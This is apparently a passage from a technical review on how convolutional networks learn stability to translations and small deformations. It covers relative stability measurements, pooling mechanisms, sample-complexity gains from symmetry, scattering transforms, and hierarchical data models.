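Before training, R_f was close to 1 for all the architectures and datasets. After training, it was generally between 0.01 and 0.1 for ResNets and EfficientNets, two families of modern convolutional networks. Reaching this range took at least about 1,000 training images, and for ResNets, R_f then fell roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the training set. R_f also fell when the training set contained no shifted or warped copies, so data augmentation was not the main reason for the drop.

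Older designs did not learn this. In a fully connected network, whose architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbours, R_f rose during training. In LeNet, an early convolutional network, R_f reached about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other datasets.

Petrini and colleagues then compared 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the test error followed

error ≈ 0.2 √R_f.

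The formula gives an error of 20% for R_f = 1, 6% for R_f = 0.1 and 2% for R_f = 0.01. The correlation between the logarithms of R_f and the measured error was 0.97.

### Absolute stability and noise

Mallat's framework suggests a different predictor, which is how far a warp moves the features compared with the distance between different images. Petrini and colleagues measured this as D_f, the squared change in the output under a warp divided by the typical squared distance between the outputs for two test images. They defined G_f in the same way for noise, so R_f = D_f/G_f. The table gives the correlation of each quantity with the test error, again using logarithms.

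| Dataset | Sensitivity to warps, D_f | Sensitivity to noise, G_f | Relative stability, R_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.94 |
| MNIST | 0.71 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.74 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.81 |

On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, R_f predicts error much better than D_f does. On MNIST and Tiny ImageNet it is only slightly better, and on SVHN D_f is better. The conclusion that absolute stability is only weakly linked to performance therefore rests mainly on CIFAR-10, and even there, networks that are less sensitive to warps tend to have lower error.

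The negative correlations are more surprising. More accurate networks were more sensitive to noise, and G_f always increased with the size of the training set. Mallat requires features that are robust to both warps and noise, but more training data reliably improved only R_f, the ratio of the two sensitivities. D_f sometimes rose with more data and sometimes fell. The difference between D_f and R_f reconciles these results with those of Ruderman and colleagues, whose measure resembles D_f. A network can become more sensitive to warps during training and still improve its R_f if its sensitivity to noise grows faster.

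Petrini and colleagues suggest that accurate networks need steep boundaries between classes. Suppose two training images with different labels also differ in pose, which puts them far apart in pixel space. A network that ignores pose has to change its output over the much smaller distance that remains between them. This makes the output steep everywhere along the boundary between the two classes, which improves accuracy but also amplifies noise.

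### Spatial and channel pooling

In their 2022 sequel, Tomasini and colleagues examined how the layers produce this stability. Each layer of a convolutional network computes many feature images, called *channels*. *Spatial pooling* averages neighbouring positions within a channel, which reduces the effect of local shifts. *Channel pooling* combines channels whose filters are transformed versions of each other. For example, if one filter detects vertical edges and another detects slightly tilted ones, their sum changes little when an edge rotates.

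To separate spatial pooling from channel pooling, Tomasini and colleagues randomly shuffled the connections between the channels of successive layers without changing the filters. Shuffling destroys channel pooling but leaves spatial pooling intact. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, relative sensitivity still fell from layer to layer after shuffling, but by less than before. The networks therefore use both kinds of pooling.

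On CIFAR-10, the filters in layers 2 to 6 of VGG11 became smooth during training, as Ruderman and colleagues had found for similar networks. The filters in layers 1, 7 and 8 did not, and most of the stability gained there depended on the connections between channels. On ImageNet, the filters became smooth in every layer except the first.

Tomasini and colleagues also studied a toy task in which the picture contains two bright pixels and the label depends on whether they are closer than a given distance. Networks trained on this task learned almost uniform filters, so they relied on spatial pooling. The task is simple enough to calculate why pooling increases sensitivity to noise. Suppose a layer averages over N positions in a row of pixels:

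- A single bright pixel of height h becomes N values of h/N, with a squared norm of h²/N.
- Noise with standard deviation σ would mostly cancel in the average. But a ReLU first removes the negative values, which leaves a positive mean of about 0.4σ at every position, and averaging does not reduce this mean.

The squared effect of the noise, relative to the signal, therefore grows in proportion to N. Moving the bright pixel by one position has less effect as N grows. If overlapping averages have spread the pixel into a smooth bump of width N, the relative squared change is proportional to 1/N². If the averages use separate windows of width N, the pixel crosses a boundary in only one of N moves, but that move changes the output completely, so the average relative squared change is proportional to 1/N. Tomasini and colleagues confirmed these rates in trained networks.

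In this task, pooling both lowers D_f and raises G_f, so R_f falls faster than D_f alone. This could partly explain why R_f predicts accuracy so well. R_f would then be a particularly sensitive indicator of how much a network pools, and the sensitivity to noise would be a side effect of pooling rather than a benefit. The correlations with test error also persisted in networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, so they are not an artefact of clean data.

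### Correlation and cause

The correlation between R_f and error does not prove that stability makes networks accurate. The 15 architectures also differ in depth, number of parameters and other features. Pretraining an EfficientNet on ImageNet improved both its accuracy and its R_f on CIFAR-10, so better training might cause both. Gruver and colleagues' results could have the same explanation. A direct test would change only a network's stability. Petrini and colleagues' closest attempt was to train on warped copies, but this had only a small effect on R_f.

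There is better evidence that some deformation stability is necessary. Ruderman and colleagues used artificial tasks and random labels to show that networks adjust their deformation stability to the labels. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, Petrini (2023) finds that fully connected networks learn invariance to smooth deformations poorly, and that a method with fixed features may then perform better.

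But beyond a certain point, more stability does not improve accuracy. AFC is far more stable under shifts than DINOv2 but nine points less accurate, though the two also differ in size and training data. Zhang's strongest blur slightly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, and networks with pooling lost some of their initial stability during training. One would expect these results if labels are only locally symmetric.

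### Typical and worst-case deformations

R_f can be small even when the constant C is large, because R_f describes typical warps, whereas the Lipschitz condition must hold for every warp. If the output changes linearly with m coefficients of the displacement field, and all of them contribute equally to the field's size, the worst warp has √m times the effect of a typical random warp of the same size. This factor is 2.8 for the eight coefficients in the main CIFAR-10 experiments and 24 for the field with 578 coefficients described earlier.

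Other researchers have searched directly for harmful deformations. ADef, a 2018 algorithm by Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, constructs warps that change a network's answer. Deformations with only a few parameters can also be harmful. Gruver and colleagues cite 2019 work by Engstrom and colleagues in which carefully chosen shifts and rotations hurt accuracy as much as *adversarial examples*, which are images with small pixel changes designed to mislead a network.

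A local symmetry is also defined by the worst case, since every transformation below the local range must preserve the label. For 6.5% of the photographs in Shifman and Weiss's test, some one-pixel shift changed the class that DINOv2 assigned. Under DINOv2's labels, the local range of those photographs is therefore at most 1.4 pixels, the length of a diagonal one-pixel shift.

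## What these symmetries save in data and what they leave out

A learner that knows a symmetry in advance needs fewer training examples, because it can label images correctly without seeing every shifted or warped copy of them. Mallat turned to symmetries because learning in high dimension would otherwise take far too many examples. So whether translations and small deformations explain how images can be learned depends on how many examples they save.

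### Knowing where the object is

Anselmi and colleagues compare the number of dimensions that images occupy with and without translation. They consider images of p × p pixels, each showing an object inside a window of k × k pixels on a uniform background. Non-overlapping copies of the window lie in orthogonal subspaces, so if the object can be anywhere, the images spread over all p² dimensions. An oracle that moved every object to the centre would reduce this to k² dimensions.

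The number of examples a linear learner needs grows in proportion to the dimension d, because approximating every weight vector of norm up to 1 to within ε takes about ε^(−d) candidates, and the number of examples needed to choose among N candidates grows like log N, which here is d log(1/ε). The oracle reduces the dimension from p² to k², so the learner needs fewer examples by a factor of (p/k)². For a 32-pixel object in a 128-pixel image, the dimension falls from 16,384 to 1,024, a factor of 16.

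An invariant feature map should save as much data as the oracle. But Anselmi and colleagues add that small deformations affect the dimension much less than shifts do. This is compatible with Mallat's view that translations are the weaker symmetry, because they and Mallat measure different things. A shift has only two parameters but can carry an object into an orthogonal subspace, whereas a small deformation has hundreds of parameters and leaves most of the object where it was. A count of linear dimensions therefore captures little of the variation from deformations, and a better estimate needs a learner that can fit nonlinear functions.

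### A gain equal to the number of transformations

Bietti and colleagues analyse such a learner. They treat an image as a list of d numbers with norm 1, assume that images are spread evenly over the unit sphere, and represent each transformation as a reordering of the numbers, as in a wrap-around shift. The learner is *kernel ridge regression*, which predicts a value for a new image from its similarity to each training image, with a penalty on complicated solutions. An ordinary kernel κ(⟨x, x′⟩) measures similarity by the inner product. The invariant kernel averages this over all the transformations in a group G with |G| members:

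K_G(x, x′) = (1/|G|) Σ κ(⟨g.x, x′⟩).

If the target function is invariant, both kernels can approximate it equally well. But the invariant kernel excludes many wrong functions, so noise in the training data affects it less.

Any function on the sphere is a sum of *spherical harmonics*, polynomials that play the role of waves. Counting the harmonics that the group G leaves unchanged shows how many functions invariance excludes. With only two coordinates, the sphere is a circle and swapping the coordinates is a reflection, which preserves exactly half of the waves at each frequency. In general, the fraction left unchanged approaches 1/|G| as the degree of the polynomials grows, where |G| is the number of transformations in the group. With enough data, the invariant kernel therefore performs as if it had |G| times as many examples. Bietti and colleagues also show that, under their assumptions,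 no method can asymptotically gain more.

The amount of data needed for the full gain depends on the group. For the d wrap-around shifts of a row of d pixels, the gain approaches d quickly. If each block of 8 pixels can shift separately, a row of 1,024 pixels has 8^128 transformations, but many of them move only a few pixels and exclude few functions of low degree, so the full gain takes much more data. In a simulation with 12 coordinates, the improvement likewise took more data to appear with blocks of 2 than with blocks of 6.

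### Sets of small deformations

Small deformations do not form a group, so Bietti and colleagues extend the result to sets of transformations. They assume that the target comes from the kind of averaging over transformed copies described earlier. The gain again depends on the size of the set. As a model of small deformations, they take all reorderings σ of a row of pixels that satisfy

|σ(u) − σ(v) − (u − v)| ≤ ε |u − v|

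for every pair of positions, where ε plays the part of the largest gradient. Since pixels can only move by whole steps, ε has to reach 2 before the set contains anything other than shifts. At ε = 2 it has at least 1.714^d members, so the gain can grow exponentially with the number of pixels, compared with a gain of only d for shifts. This supports Mallat's claim that deformations constrain a labelling function far more than translations do.

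However, the model only roughly approximates warps. At ε = 2 it allows neighbouring pixels to swap places, which no diffeomorphism can do. Bietti and colleagues compare these transformations to local shuffling, and argue only that the set has roughly the right size.

### The exponent that symmetry does not change

Suppose that the target is merely Lipschitz in pixel distance. The expected squared error then falls with the number of examples n like

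n^(−2/(d+1)).

For an image of 1,024 pixels, halving the squared error takes 2^(1025/2), or roughly 2^512, times as much data. Knowing that all 1,024 shifts preserve the answer multiplies the effective amount of data by 2^10, which lowers the squared error by 1.3%.

The exponential gain from deformations does better, but the proven gain still reduces the squared error by less than a factor of 3. If a symmetry multiplies the effective number of examples by c^d, the squared error falls by a factor of c^(2d/(d+1)), which is close to c² for any large image, and the proven gain has c below 1.714. Halving the error again requires multiplying the number of examples by the same factor as it would without the symmetry.

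The exponent depends on the dimension of the data and the smoothness of the target. If images varied in only 30 independent directions, halving the error would take about 2^16 (65,536) times as much data, which is still impractical. If the target had about d/2 bounded derivatives, four times as much data would halve the error, but there is no obvious reason for a labelling function for photographs to have 500 derivatives. Bietti and colleagues conclude that learning from high-dimensional data probably relies on further structure, such as local parts, hierarchy and features that the learner adapts to the task.

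### Scattering features with simple classifiers

We can learn little about a particular dataset from worst-case rates. A more direct test is to use the scattering transform as a fixed feature map and train only a simple classifier.

Bruna and Mallat did this for MNIST's handwritten digits in 2012. The table gives their error rates in percent. The SVM (support vector machine) is a flexible classifier that uses a Gaussian kernel. The affine classifier is the earlier one that ignores the directions in which each class varies most.

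| Training digits | Raw pixels, SVM | Local Fourier modulus, SVM | Scattering, affine | Scattering, SVM | Trained convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15.4 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.18 |
| 1,000 | 8.2 | 3.74 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.21 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.03 | 1.4 | 1.52 |
| 10,000 | 3.11 | 1.65 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 60,000 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

A classifier trained on scattering features from 5,000 digits had the same error as one of the same type trained on raw pixels from 60,000, a twelvefold saving in data. Scattering also clearly beat the trained network when data were scarce, but with 60,000 digits it led by only 10 of the 10,000 test images. The best window was 8 pixels wide, about the largest displacement between digits of the same class, as one would expect if most of the saving comes from handling shifts and warps.

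Textures suit the method for a different reason. Averaging over the whole picture removes their random variation from place to place. On CUReT, a collection of 61 materials photographed in different poses and lighting, the affine classifier had an error of 0.2% with 46 training images per material, compared with 1% when it used the Fourier power spectrum and 17% when it used raw pixels.

Photographs of objects are harder to classify. *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* adds filtering across wavelet angles, selects the most useful coefficients for each class and trains an SVM on them. Its accuracies, in percent, appear below next to the best results it cites for features learned without labels and for supervised networks.

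| Dataset | Scattering | Features learned without labels | Supervised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.8 | 60.8 | 65.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 91.4 |
| Caltech-256 | 43.6 | 50.7 | 70.6 |

Fixed geometry thus did roughly as well as most unsupervised learning of the time, and much worse than supervised learning. The Caltech comparison is a little unfair, because the supervised networks had first trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. But the gap has widened a great deal since. The DINOv3 features mentioned earlier, trained without labels, reach 96.0% on CIFAR-100, so some of what fixed geometry lacks can be learned without labels.

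### Learning the rest of the network

The gap could arise because scattering discards details that the classifier needs, or because it keeps them but leaves too much irrelevant variation in the features. Keeping scattering as the first stage and training the layers after it can distinguish the two causes, because later layers cannot recover details that scattering has discarded.

Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017) built such hybrids for ImageNet in *Scaling the Scattering Transform*. In one, the learned layers after scattering are 1 × 1 convolutions, which combine the channels at each position without using neighbouring positions. This hybrid matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular for images in 2012. According to the follow-up, *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018), it has six learned layers, compared with AlexNet's eight,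 and processes each 16 × 16 region separately until its final, fully connected layers.

A second design feeds the scattering output into a more modern residual network. With 10 layers, it had a top-5 error of 11.4%, comparable to that of an ordinary residual network with 18 layers. Top-5 error is the share of photographs for which the correct class is not among the network's five best guesses. Oyallon and colleagues also found that hybrids could outperform fully trained networks on small subsets of CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, another dataset with few labels.

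So with small windows, scattering keeps enough information to do much better than the fixed features did. But it does not contract irrelevant variation enough, and much of the further contraction must come from combining channels, since that is all a 1 × 1 convolution can do. Some of this variation is rotation, and the learned layers of the first hybrid became invariant to it. *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* also lists variation across colours and scales, which its features do not combine. It notes that the hard part is finding out which groups matter, since computing invariants for a given group is not difficult.

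A related design by Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2021) keeps the wavelets and the modulus fixed at every stage and learns only the layers between them, which mix and reduce the channels. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) compare this design with a network that starts as an exact copy of the scattering transform and then adjusts all its filters, with an optional penalty for moving far from the starting point. They prove a bound on the gap between training and test error that is proportional to R/√M, where R is the distance the weights may move and M is the number of training images. Halving R therefore gives the same bound with a quarter of the data.

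They tested the networks on two texture collections, satellite images and photographs of materials. With very little training data, the adjusted scattering network was more accurate than the fixed transform, the design by Zarka and colleagues, and a network of the same shape that started from random weights. On the photographs of materials, which least resemble pure textures, the design by Zarka and colleagues overtook it as the training data increased. The built-in symmetries thus help most when data are scarce, and learned combinations of channels become more valuable with more data.

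### Symmetries built layer by layer

To explain what these combinations do, Mallat treats the channel number of each value in a convolutional layer as a coordinate, in addition to the value's position. A transformation can then move values along the channel coordinate just as a shift moves them across the picture.

Rotation is the simplest example. Suppose the first layer filters an image with copies of one wavelet at eight angles, 22.5° apart, and takes the modulus. If the image turns by 45°, each of the eight feature images turns too, and its values move two places along the list of channels, because the wavelet at 45° now detects what the wavelet at 0° detected before. The next layer can handle this shift along the channels the way scattering handles ordinary shifts, by filtering along the angles with wavelets, taking the modulus and averaging. Before the selection of coefficients, adding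 wavelets along the angles raised accuracy in the experiments above from 70.0% to 74.5% on Caltech-101 and from 80.3% to 81.5% on CIFAR-10.

Musical pitch works in a similar way. Raising a note's pitch multiplies all its frequencies by the same factor without shortening the note, so stretching time can't produce the change. If each channel responds to a narrow band of frequencies, and the bands are evenly spaced on the musical scale, a change of pitch is approximately a shift along the channels.

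In Mallat's general scheme, each layer adds a new group of transformations H_j to the group G_(j−1) that the network already handles:

G_j = G_(j−1) ⋊ H_j.

G_0 contains the translations. The symbol ⋊ denotes a *semidirect product*, in which the new transformations may also act on the old ones, as when a rotation changes the direction of a shift. Mallat proves that if a network's symmetries have this form, the linear part of every layer is a convolution over the previous layer's group. Early groups might contain rotations or changes of lighting, and later ones might contain changes from one style of chair to another. Small deformations reappear at every level, since values can move by different amounts along the channels as well as across the picture.

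*Learning Stable Group Invariant Representations with Convolutional Networks* had already proposed in 2013 that successive layers deal with successive factors of a group. It also explains why a single layer would not be enough. Marshall Stone proved that for any continuous family of norm-preserving transformations with one parameter t, such as horizontal shifts, some change of coordinates turns the transformation into multiplication of each coefficient by a phase e^(iωt). The moduli of the coefficients are then exactly invariant. For shifts, these are the Fourier moduli, which are unstable under stretching, and similar instability is to be expected for other families. The paper therefore recommends localised filters for each group, but it contains no experiments.

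In Mallat's account, channels also preserve the margin between classes. Contracting along a group's orbits brings images closer, and two images from different classes might merge. The filters can prevent this by sending the two images to separate sets of channels, which Mallat calls *fibres*, because the next contraction acts only within each fibre. As more pairs of images come close to merging in deeper layers, the network needs more fibres, and their channels respond to more specific patterns.

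Researchers have verified little of this beyond the first few groups. The rotation and pitch examples use hand-picked groups. The 2017 hybrid learned invariance to rotation, and the channel-shuffling experiments described earlier show that trained networks use the connections between channels to become stable, but neither result identifies a group for changes as complex as the style of a chair. Mallat says general deep networks need not satisfy the factorisation except for translations, and he calls the groups a "mathematical ghost" behind the filters because training never computes them. He adds that the theory still lacks measures of complexity, approximation theorems and a guarantee that training finds suitable filters.

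The scheme also has difficulty with discrete differences, such as whether a chair has armrests or whether the top of a handwritten 4 is open or closed, because it uses continuous groups.

### Parts that can replace each other

Hierarchical data models describe such discrete changes. In the *Random Hierarchy Model*, which Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues introduced in 2023, a class label produces s high-level features, each of these produces s lower-level features, and so on for L levels. Each feature can produce any of m combinations of lower-level features, called *synonyms*. Exchanging one synonym for another changes the input but not the label. The two forms of the 4 would be synonyms.

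We can compare the earlier example with a dataset whose inputs each have 1,024 positions, arranged in five levels of 2 × 2 blocks (s = 4, L = 5), with ten classes and m = 10 synonyms per feature. Each class contains 10^341 different inputs. In experiments, deep networks needed a number of examples close to the number of classes times m^L, which is one million here. The number shallow networks needed grew exponentially with input size.

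Deep networks can learn from so few examples because all synonyms of a feature have the same correlation with the label. Once the training set is large enough to measure these correlations despite sampling noise, the network can group the synonyms together, which leaves an easier problem with one fewer level. The model is not bound by the rate for Lipschitz functions because the target does not have to be smooth in pixel distance.

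*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that about m^L examples are enough for a deep convolutional network to learn the hierarchy when gradient descent trains it one layer at a time. The proof assumes that the network's blocks match those of the hierarchy. The other half of the conjecture, that shallow networks need exponentially more examples, remains unproved. The hierarchy model also has no deformations, because every feature has a fixed place.

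Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, add them by leaving empty space around the features. Each informative feature can occupy any of s₀ + 1 places, and moving it among these places does not change the label, much as the lines of a sketched dog can move slightly without making it a different animal. This is a discrete version of a small warp. They found that a convolutional network needs about

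(s₀ + 1)² × (number of classes) × m^L

examples, up to a constant. For a locally connected network, which looks at the same patches but has separate weights for each position, the first factor is (s₀ + 1)^L, because each weight sees an informative feature in only a small share of the examples.

Suppose a row of 1,024 positions has five levels, with two features per block and two possible places for each feature. The features at all levels can then be placed in 2^62 ways. If the measured formulas hold for a hierarchy this deep, these displacements multiply the data needed by only 4 for the convolutional network and by 32 for the locally connected one, so convolution reduces the data needed by a factor of 8. Tomasini and Wyart can explain the factor for locally connected networks, but not yet why the factor for convolutional networks is a square.

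Their main result is that insensitivity to displacements, insensitivity to synonyms and a low test error all appeared at about the same number of training examples. This happens because displaced copies of a feature have the same correlation with the label as its synonyms do, so the network groups them all at once. This could explain why relative stability R_f correlates with test error in trained networks. If so, stability to warps indicates that a network has learned the hierarchy, and need not be the main cause of its accuracy.

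The model differs from photographs in at least one respect. In the model, Tomasini and Wyart found the same coincidence even in fully connected networks, whereas on real images the R_f of such networks rose during training. This does not refute the model, because the two studies use different measures of sensitivity, and photograph collections may be too small for fully connected networks to learn the hierarchy.

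Testing the prediction on photographs requires a way to exchange synonyms in them, which Tomasini and Wyart did not have. They suggest using diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Adding a limited amount of noise to a photograph and then removing it can replace small details while keeping the larger composition.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) provides indirect evidence that real data have such a hierarchy. If only correlations between pairs of pixels mattered, a generative model should learn broad, low-frequency structure first. The Random Hierarchy Model predicts the opposite order, from local to global, and the thesis reports this order in real systems. This finding supports the hierarchical half of the combined model, but the thesis does not test whether networks learn to ignore deformations and synonyms together.
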